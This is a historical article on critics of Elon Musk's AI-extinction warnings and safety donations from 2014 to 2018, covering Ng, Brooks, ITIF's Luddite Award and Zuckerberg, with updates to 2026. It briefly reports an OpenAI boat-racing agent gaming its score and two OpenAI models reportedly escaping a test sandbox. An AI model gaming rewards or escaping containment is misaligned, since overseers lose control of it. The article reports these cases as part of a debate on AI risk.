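# Critics of Elon Musk's AI warnings and safety donations, 2014 to 2018

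## Musk's warnings and gifts, 2014 to 2017

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, began warning publicly in 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent them from causing serious harm. That December he helped found OpenAI, the nonprofit laboratory that later created ChatGPT. Several well-known technologists and a Washington think tank objected at the time. Some argued that dangerous AI was too far off to work on, and others that the warnings themselves did harm.

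When the argument began, deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) had transformed speech and image recognition within a few years, and the big internet companies were competing to hire people who understood it. Musk spoke as an industrialist with a large audience rather than as an expert in the field, which is partly why researchers felt they had to answer him.

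### The warnings

In early August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the same tweet he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. In the book, Bostrom argues that even a system without malice might pursue a goal that differs from what people want, and be capable enough that nobody could stop it.

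That October Musk went further at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He compared AI's builders to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. He also described AI as perhaps the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so this was a much stronger claim than that AI might eliminate jobs or cause accidents. Musk gave no date or mechanism with the demon comparison, but he did call for an international regulatory framework to oversee the technology.

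Nearly three years later, on July 15, 2017, Musk made the same request at greater length at a meeting of the National Governors Association. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought they would do everything better than people, but he spent more of his answer on safety. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*.

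Musk argued that governments usually regulate an industry late, setting up an agency only after bad things happen, the public protests and many years pass. He accepted that this had been tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures hurt some people but did not destroy society. If a failure of AI could end civilization, however, regulating after the failure would be too late. He therefore demanded that officials be "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive".

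Musk also argued that a company whose rival is building AI has to build it too or be crushed, and that its shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster. No firm can slow down alone without falling behind. A regulator, he said, could tell all of them to pause at once and let them proceed when it was satisfied that the work was safe. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which he thought even committed libertarians would not want to abolish. He added that he opposed over-regulation.

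In his answer to Sandoval, Musk did not say what a regulator should test for or which systems it should cover, and the American agencies he named as examples are federal, so no governor controls them. He also based some of his authority on private knowledge that his listeners could not check. He told the governors that he had "exposure to the most cutting edge AI" and that people should be really concerned.

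### The 2015 open letter and the $10 million

Musk's first gift grew out of a conference of AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-area nonprofit founded in 2014 to study large-scale risks from technology, organized the meeting. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for it, and Musk attended. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2015), which helped organize the conference and had Musk as an adviser, the meeting produced a paper on research priorities and an open letter supporting that research.

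The 2015 open letter was mild enough that researchers could sign it without accepting Musk's warning about demons. It called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The call for proposals for the grants competition that followed, quoted in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), explained that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The call described this as a considerable widening of the field, whose techniques had until then been neutral about purpose. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) noted that the letter's signatories included AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought.

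Musk cited the letter as his reason for donating. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) carried his statement of January 15, 2015: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing $10 million. Musk thus justified the money by pointing to the profession's own opinion, which is relevant to assessing his critics. The letter can't fully explain his motives, because he was already worried when he tweeted about nuclear weapons five months before it. By his own account, he took the letter as evidence that serious people wanted to work on AI safety.

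Press accounts often confused the January letter, which called for research but no prohibitions, with a second FLI letter, which Musk also signed. Published at the end of July 2015, the second letter called on governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. It concerned machines that an army might build on purpose within years, whereas Musk's own warnings concerned systems that escape their makers' control. The letters were easy to confuse because of the overlap in names and dates, and because one of the projects FLI had chosen for its grants a few weeks earlier dealt with keeping AI-driven weapons under human control.

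FLI announced those grants on July 1, 2015. It had picked 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants, or roughly one in eight, and planned to award them about $7 million over as long as three years. Kumar lists a wide spread of subjects:

- At Berkeley and Oxford, among other places, teams would develop ways for AI systems to learn what people prefer by watching their behavior.
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions.
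- Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American AI association, would study how a system can notice that it is failing in an unfamiliar situation.
- Michael Webb of Stanford would look at the economic effects of AI.
- Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

Oxford and Cambridge would also get a joint center for AI policy. Of the projects FLI singled out in its announcement, only Fallenstein's was explicitly about superintelligence. Daniel Dewey, the FLI officer who oversaw the program, explained the idea by comparing AI research to a nuclear plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

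Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had set up, contributed $1,186,000 of the roughly $7 million, so Vanian was slightly wrong to describe the $7 million as part of Musk's $10 million. Its staff had read the first-round proposals with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and had concluded that good projects would go unfunded without more money. Musk's share of the round was therefore about $5.8 million. That figure is only as exact as FLI's rounded total, but it fits the terms of his gift, which allowed up to $6 million for the round and required FLI to pay the money out evenly, at $2 million a year. FLI kept the remaining $4 million or so for later work in whichever areas turned out most promising.

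The grants were small even by academic standards. Seven million dollars split among 37 teams averages about $190,000 each, and the policy center presumably received more than that. FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to be funded.

### OpenAI: $1 billion announced, $38 million paid

Musk's larger gift went to OpenAI, which he founded with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and they agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Both phrases come from the record in Musk's later lawsuit against the company, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarized in a January 2026 order (*Musk v. Altman*, FindLaw). A person could easily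 favor one gift and oppose the other, because FLI's grantees studied how to make AI safe, while OpenAI set out to build AGI safely.

OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch, a figure Musk had suggested. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. He offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. The other named backers included Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon and Infosys. The founders said at the launch that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years.

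Most of the pledged money never arrived. TechStory, drawing on tax filings, reported that OpenAI's nonprofit received a total of $133.2 million through 2021. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

For years, there were conflicting claims about how much Musk gave OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million. His lawyer later put the figure at about $45 million, Fortune (2025) reported. The court order gives approximately $38 million, in a section the judge described as undisputed unless otherwise noted. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Musk testified in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He added that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist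 without him. The $38 million is under 4 percent of the announced $1 billion, more than a quarter of everything the nonprofit received through 2021, and between six and seven times what he put into the first FLI round.

According to the order, Musk donated $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, his total is about $25 million, or roughly five quarterly payments. Those payments stopped because of a dispute over OpenAI's structure. In 2017 the founders concluded that AGI would need far more capital than charity could supply, and they began to discuss a for-profit structure. On September 20 Musk wrote that he would give nothing more until the others made a firm commitment to stay with the nonprofit; otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. OpenAI says that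 Musk wanted a for-profit too, provided that he had majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. It also says that he withheld funds during the negotiation, leaving Hoffman to cover salaries. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent for more than two years, so about a quarter of his total came after he had left.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts by becoming a business. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that an advisory jury found on May 18, 2026 that he had filed too late, and that the judge accepted the finding. The jury did not rule on the merits, and Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

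### The critics and their interests

The main critics spoke at different points in this sequence, and each had a stake in how the public felt about AI.

Rodney Brooks answered Musk's warnings in November 2014, before Musk had pledged anything. Brooks was a roboticist who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, and he was then selling factory robots through his company Rethink Robotics. Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu and ran its AI research, made his best-known remarks in March 2015, between the pledge and the grants.

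The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation and gets part of its funding from technology companies. It made its case most publicly in January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, with a mock prize called the Luddite Award. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, responded in the same month as Musk's speech to the governors. Facebook depended on AI to run its products and would have been subject to the kind of regulator Musk proposed.

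Musk had his own stake in AI regulation. By 2017, Tesla and his brain-implant company Neuralink were both investing heavily in AI, and he had helped set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. A rule requiring every laboratory to pause would have restricted his companies too, but it would also have held back Google, the competitor he feared most.

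## Ng and Brooks: dangerous AI is too far off to work on

Ng and Brooks both accepted that a machine might one day be as intelligent as a person, but they thought that day was so distant that worrying about it in the 2010s was pointless. Ng mainly argued that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem. Brooks thought that Musk and others had misread what the new AI systems could do.

### Ng's Mars argument and its versions

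Ng gave his best-known answer about six weeks after Musk's pledge to FLI, in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, people might have colonized Mars and many might be dying of pollution there, and somebody could then ask how he had failed to care. But he said it was "just not productive" to work on that now. He said some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that".

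Ng thought human-level AI was so far off because it would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". English-to-Chinese translation systems had by then processed nearly every text that exists in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn in a very different way.

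Ng kept comparing fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though he described the feared AI in different ways. In March 2016, he told a San Francisco conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a Quora answer from the same year, which HuffPost republished (Ng, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*), he referred to "AI evil superintelligence" and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. At Stanford in March 2017, he used the phrase "evil AI killer robots", according to Lynch (2017).

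In 2015 Ng explained why he did not work on the problem himself, which left other people free to try. In the later versions he made fun of worrying about it at all, although in 2016 he still said he didn't object to committees studying it, as long as he didn't have to sit on one. The phrase "killer robots" also made the subject less clear, because it fits the weapons in FLI's second letter better than it fits Musk's warnings.

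Ng wanted people to worry about jobs instead. In the 2015 interview he expected smart machines to displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he said AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income or, since he doubted that the United States was ready for one, paying people to study. In 2017 he said at Stanford that hype about evil AI served to whitewash job displacement. That July, a few hours after Musk had mocked Zuckerberg's understanding of AI on Twitter, Ng told another audience that society was "over-investing" its attention in evil AI and "under-investing" in job disruption, according to VentureBeat's editor, Blaise Zerega.

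Ng offered little evidence for this causal claim. In the Quora answer he said policy makers were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom", but he named no policy or budget. FLI's first grants, meanwhile, included a study of AI's economic effects.

### Brooks's case from robotics

Brooks had made a longer argument in November 2014 in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay for his company's website that the robotics site Robohub republished. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

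Brooks began by describing deep learning, which lets a machine sort inputs into classes, such as pictures with and without cats, and fit curves to data over time, for example to predict from the temperature of a jet engine part that it is about to fail. A system that finds cats does not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It cannot explain how it knows something or when the knowledge applies. It also has no intent, and he saw nothing in deep learning that would give it any.

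He thought faster computers would not fill these gaps. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, but engineers had only recently managed to land one on a branch, as birds do. They succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling wings, helped by extra computing power. Attempts to write down common sense directly had also disappointed him. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent two decades encoding everyday facts as logical sentences without producing a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

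Brooks then turned to the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot. It starts on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids stairs and circles over a patch of floor while its sensors detect dirt rattling in the suction system. But it does not know that people exist, so it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle, which a sheep would not do. It also does not know that its job is to clean somebody's house.

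Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outmaneuver people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He expected each of these to be much harder than landing on a branch, and expected achieving all of them to take thousands of scientists and engineers, most likely for centuries. He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

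In September 2017 Brooks (2017) also explained why intelligent people got this wrong. When a stranger gives us good directions in fluent English, we reasonably assume that he can also tell us how to pay for the bus. We infer general competence from one performance. This works with people because someone who can do one thing can usually do related things, but it fails with machines. A person who captions a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether you can eat one and whether a three-month-old can play. The captioning systems of 2017 could not answer any questions, so anyone who judged them as they would judge a person would badly overestimate them.

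Brooks's list of missing abilities is the strongest part of his case, and it was a fair description of the AI systems of the time. But it doesn't show how fast AI was progressing. His estimate of centuries came from his own sense of how hard each ability would be to achieve.

### "Evil" and misaligned values

Both men described the danger as a machine that turns evil, and much of their reassurance depended on that description. Ng told Splinter that he saw no way for "the software we write" to turn evil, and that most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to building sentient machines. Brooks thought a dangerous machine would need to intend harm. But Bostrom worried about misaligned values, meaning goals that differ from people's, and a machine could have those without malice and perhaps without sentience.

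Readers of LessWrong, a forum where people had long debated AI risk, raised this objection to Ng's interview in the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI"). "AIs don't turn evil," one wrote. Another thought that even describing a system as deviating from its programming made it sound too human, because it would follow its program exactly, and the program would depart from what the programmers valued.

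OpenAI soon had a small example of a system that was no more aware of people than a Roomba but still did something its makers did not want. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, described how OpenAI trained it to collect as many points as possible in a boat-racing video game. The system got its points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

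Brooks addressed misaligned values separately in 2017 and conceded that "there could be versions of this that are true". He cited websites that keep showing ads for flights to a city after you have bought your ticket, which he blamed on badly designed evaluation functions. He rejected the extreme version, in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing.

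That does not answer Bostrom, because a machine could understand that people object and still carry on if its goals gave their objections no weight. Brooks needed to show that understanding people's wishes would also motivate a machine to respect them, and he did not try to.

### Working on a distant problem

If the trouble can appear in a boat-racing game, researchers can study it before anyone builds a superintelligence. The 2015 open letter ended on this point, saying there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today" (Future of Life Institute, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). In 2016, about a year after Ng said he could not find anything to work on, Dario Amodei, who had earlier worked with Ng, published an influential paper with Paul Christiano and several other colleagues on safety problems that researchers could investigate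 in the learning systems of the day.

The Mars comparison also works only if everyone would see the problem coming. People would have to land on Mars, settle there and multiply for generations, and anyone could count them, but nobody has a comparable measure of AI progress. Brooks himself cited evidence of this, an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and forecasters in every period tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. "To me that says that no one knows," Brooks wrote. If no one knows, he had no good basis for "centuries" either, and a small effort at preparation looks sensible.

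Ng's position was stronger than his critics allowed. One LessWrong commenter compared AI to fire, which burned people from the start, and argued that people should not have waited for proof that it was safe before using it. Another replied that fire does not improve itself. Researchers in 2015 also could not know what kind of system they were preparing for, so some early work was bound to be irrelevant. Even so, a person could think Musk's alarm excessive and still want to start preparing. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Metz that Musk's views were extreme, but said in the same interview that researchers should "use the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for what might come decades later.

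Brooks also favored waiting because he thought people would adapt as machines changed. He wrote in 2017 that merely annoying machines would come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than an evil superintelligence, and only much later the superintelligence itself. Something like this sequence may have begun. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The warning came early, as Brooks had predicted, but the employees evidently doubted that they would have time to adapt without help.

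The writer and podcaster Sam Harris had put that worry to Brooks in March 2018, during a debate at a private Amazon conference in Palm Springs. Metz, who obtained a recording, reported that Harris expected an arms race to leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied, implying that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. Harris said he would take that personally "if it actually made sense". Brooks was drawing on a serious point he had developed the year before, that people can credit a remote enough technology with unlimited powers and no evidence will refute them. But it was a poor reply to Harris, because observers can check whether companies and countries are racing.

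### Whether the warners were outsiders

At the end of the debate, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, took the microphone. He said the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not the researchers working on AI. Among those researchers, he said, the idea that it was time to start worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

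Brooks had been saying much the same since Musk's speech to the governors in July 2017. In a TechCrunch interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he named the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees among those who called AI an existential threat, and said "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to get anything working as a product. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported his suggestion to Musk: "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." The jibe had some force, since that system had been in use during a fatal crash in Florida the year before. It was also somewhat at odds with the claim that Musk was a stranger to AI.

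Many of the people who signed the 2015 open letter worked in AI. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it at launch, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. FLI's later list of signatories includes Oren Etzioni and the best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

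Etzioni's signature was consistent with his views, because the letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed it, and in September 2026 he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). The signatures are therefore good evidence against Ng's view that nobody could usefully start work, but only weak evidence that insiders shared Musk's fear. Some insiders did share at least his premise. Metz wrote that the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed the self-learning methods behind DeepMind's Go-playing program offered a path to superintelligence.

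Practical experience is also a less reliable guide to timing than Brooks supposed. The analysis he cited had found no difference between experts' and amateurs' predictions. Leading researchers had expected to wait another decade for a Go program that could beat a professional, and LeCun called it unlikely two weeks before DeepMind announced one in January 2016.

By 2026 the fear was common within the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Christiano, who signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student, had long expected the technology to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control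 "in the very near term".

### The forecasts in 2026

Brooks's most dated claim is his 2017 statement that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a new student could after a month of a first programming course. He took this to show how far AI was from being able to improve itself. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. Brooks was probably right about what AI could do in 2017, but he wrongly inferred that such a large gap would take a long time to close.

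His Frisbee test is similarly dated, since chatbots that accept images can now answer the questions he listed. The warning behind it is still somewhat useful. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he described asking ChatGPT how to run freshly compiled code on a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions that used plausible names for system functions that did not exist.

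Brooks published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and has publicly graded them every January since, which few forecasters do. He predicted that the "next big thing" after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already in print. He counts large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, as a success on both points, though he admits that "I had no idea it would be LLMs". The grade is generous, because LLMs are themselves a form of deep learning. He also acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, which he called a narrow field.

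Brooks's doubts about robots have held up much better. In January 2026 he found that progress on robot hands with fingers had been very slow, and that nobody had demonstrated a home robot that could get through a cluttered house with even one step in it. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled two predictions 18 months early. He had said that robots that could physically help old people with several daily tasks, or carry a parcel from a van into a house, would not be in use before 2028, and he now saw no chance of either arriving sooner.

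Many of these predictions take the form "no earlier than", which favors a pessimist. Brooks also has a stake in the subject, since his current company supplies wheeled robots to warehouses and factories. Others agree with him about the state of robotics, though. Robohub reported in November 2026 that the new AI100 report, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, lists AI that acts through a physical body among the open grand challenges. But the success of his predictions does little to support his argument against Musk. In 2014 he wrote that a malevolent AI would need dexterous hands "and/or other tools", and a system that can write and run software already has tools.

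The lizard forecast runs until 2044, and nobody has said how to measure a lizard's intentionality.

Ng was right in 2015 that AI needed new ideas. One arrived a little over two years later, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind LLMs. They tested it mainly on translation, the task Ng had used to show how far AI had to go. He has barely changed his conclusion since. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Researchers who say 10 percent are giving a probability a million times higher, though not always for the same outcome or period. In late 2025 Ng still called AI "limited" and said it would not replace people anytime soon, according to NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings "much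 more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

Ng has changed his view on jobs considerably. He once said that talk of evil AI hid the danger of job losses, but he now considers that danger overblown too. "There will be no AI jobpocalypse," he wrote in his newsletter in May 2026, calling stories of mass unemployment "irresponsible and damaging" (The Batch's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026)). He cited strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3 percent, though elsewhere the same issue described the signals as conflicting. He still expected AI to change many people's work, but he hoped the stories of mass unemployment would lose their influence, as fears of extinction had. Four months later, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, in a post that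 drew 150 million views.

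## ITIF and Zuckerberg: the warnings themselves do harm

Ng and Brooks mostly thought that worrying about superintelligence was a waste of time. ITIF and Zuckerberg thought the warnings were harmful, because frightened people might reject technology that would make them richer, healthier and safer. A decade of spending and opinion polls now provides some evidence on whether the warnings have had that effect.

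### The Luddite Award

ITIF named an award after the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and gave it to whoever it thought had done most to hold back innovation that year. On December 21, 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and invited the public to vote in an online poll. The nominees included California's governor, for vetoing radio chips in driver's licenses, and Ohio and other states, for banning red light cameras. Another nomination went to "alarmists", including Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse".

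On January 19, 2016, after a month of voting, ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote. It gave the award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" rather than to Musk or Hawking alone. The announcement did not include the total number of votes. Anyone could vote and ITIF had picked the candidates, so the result is poor evidence of what Americans thought about AI.

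ITIF listed the campaign to ban "killer robots" as a separate nominee and named Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky under it. Musk had also signed the weapons letter, but he shared the award for his broader warnings. ITIF opposed the weapons campaign on different grounds. Gizmodo Australia quoted its view that robots could replace soldiers on the battlefield and might even reduce civilian casualties.

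Musk was an odd choice for an award about opposing technology. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) pointed out that a year earlier, ITIF had given the award to four states for stopping Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. On the day ITIF announced the new nominees, SpaceX launched a rocket and landed it back on Earth. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but that they had "given aid and comfort" to a growing anti-technology movement.

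### How fear was supposed to slow AI

Atkinson thought "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would do harm by frightening the public and policymakers. He wrote that no legislator would want to be known as the "godfather" of the technology that destroyed humanity, so politicians would become reluctant to fund AI research. He expected private investment and adoption to suffer as well. Productivity, jobs and wages would then grow more slowly. ITIF (2015) called the need to raise living standards quickly one of the central challenges of the time, so it considered even a delay harmful.

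He also thought fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, if it ever came. If so, the fear would harm people immediately and protect nobody for generations.

Atkinson's argument was plausible, but he offered little evidence that the harm he described was happening. He cited films such as *Ex Machina* and *Terminator: Genisys*, along with Bostrom's book, to show that frightening stories were popular. Neither of ITIF's announcements named a research program that had lost money because of such stories.

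He praised Musk's spending on safety research and accepted that it was "not inappropriate" to ask for safe and responsible development. "The problem is their tone scares people," he then told CNET, in remarks that ITIF (2016) reproduced. His disagreement with Musk was therefore much smaller than the name of the award suggests. Musk's comparison with summoning a demon was certainly more frightening than it had to be, but anyone who sincerely believes that a technology could kill everyone will alarm some people by saying so.

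### The replies

Russell and Tegmark (2015) answered the nominations within three days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, had signed the 2015 open letter, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, was the president of FLI, so both were defending work they were involved in. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the computer age, had also worried about machines more capable than people. They wrote that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to such people.

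They also argued that ITIF had misjudged what would slow AI down. They wanted AI research to continue, and thought a visible failure was more likely to interrupt it than a warning. Their example was the "Flash Crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading had made worse. They argued that a few accidents like that could destroy public confidence in AI, so safety research would protect the industry's funding. They accused Atkinson of appearing to want researchers to hide potential dangers rather than risk losing money.

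Andrew Maynard, who taught at Arizona State University's school for the future of innovation, defended caution more generally. In *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, Maynard (2015) wrote that voicing concerns "isn't the same as smashing the latest technology". He cited a 2002 European Environment Agency report on innovations, such as asbestos and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, that had done damage after people ignored or overlooked early warnings.

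These examples show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous. They can't show how often warnings turn out to be right, because the agency was collecting cases in which the harm had occurred. ITIF later gave an example of a warning that proved wrong. In a statement to a US Senate forum on ITIF's behalf, Omaar (2023) recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She thought it would have been misguided to halt physics research over that possibility. Physicists, though, had good reason to be calm about the collider. Cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything, and there is no similar natural record for superintelligent machines.

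Other replies concerned the insult itself. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, from February 2016, agreed that some fears of technology, such as those about vaccination, were bogus, but argued that the honest response was to point out the errors. It compared ITIF's prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to mock supposedly wasteful public spending. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research, and critics blamed him for making people afraid to take the risks that discovery requires. His awards were therefore an awkward model for ITIF, which wanted more research funding. The essay added that ITIF's awards had so far attracted little attention.

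### Zuckerberg and Musk

On November 19, 2014, more than a year before the award, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with two leading researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. They spent the meal trying to convince Musk that he was wrong about the dangers of AI. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory and described the evening to Metz. A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask which top AI researchers could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

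The disagreement became public after Musk's speech to the governors. On Sunday, July 23, 2017, a viewer of Zuckerberg's live Facebook broadcast asked him about Musk's remarks. Zuckerberg said he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "really negative" and "pretty irresponsible". "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017). He said such people were also arguing against better diagnosis for the sick, and he didn't see how they could do that in good conscience.

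Musk replied on Twitter early on Tuesday, July 25: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post about his hopes for AI in health care and self-driving cars. He did not mention Musk, but noted that a Facebook AI paper had just won an award at a "top computer vision conference". Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject well enough. Many AI experts sided with Zuckerberg. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complained that he and others had tried and failed to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

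Musk's tweet and Facebook's prize had no bearing on whether the warnings did harm. AIwire's *Regulate AI?* (2017) answered Zuckerberg better by pointing out that Musk had asked for regulation and, as far as anyone knew, did not object to AI in medicine. The two men seemed to be talking about different kinds of AI at different stages of development. Musk was also selling cars that used the technology Zuckerberg accused the naysayers of opposing. Governments already regulated cars and medical devices, and both had kept improving.

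Zuckerberg could have made a stronger case by pointing out that Musk had set no limits on the pause he wanted a regulator to be able to order, and that a pause covering driving and diagnostic software might have cost lives. Musk evidently took this concern seriously himself, since he criticized journalists on a 2018 Tesla earnings call for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. Metz found that remarkable from someone who kept warning about AI, but Musk could consistently want self-driving cars and fear a machine that can outthink everyone.

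Zuckerberg was more cautious about AI than his best-known phrase suggests. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (Lui, 2017) reports that he said in the same broadcast that "you need to be careful about how you build it". Testifying before Congress the following April, he admitted that many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand". Demis Hassabis, who considered Musk's views extreme, told Metz that Zuckerberg's were extreme too.

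### Whether the warnings slowed AI

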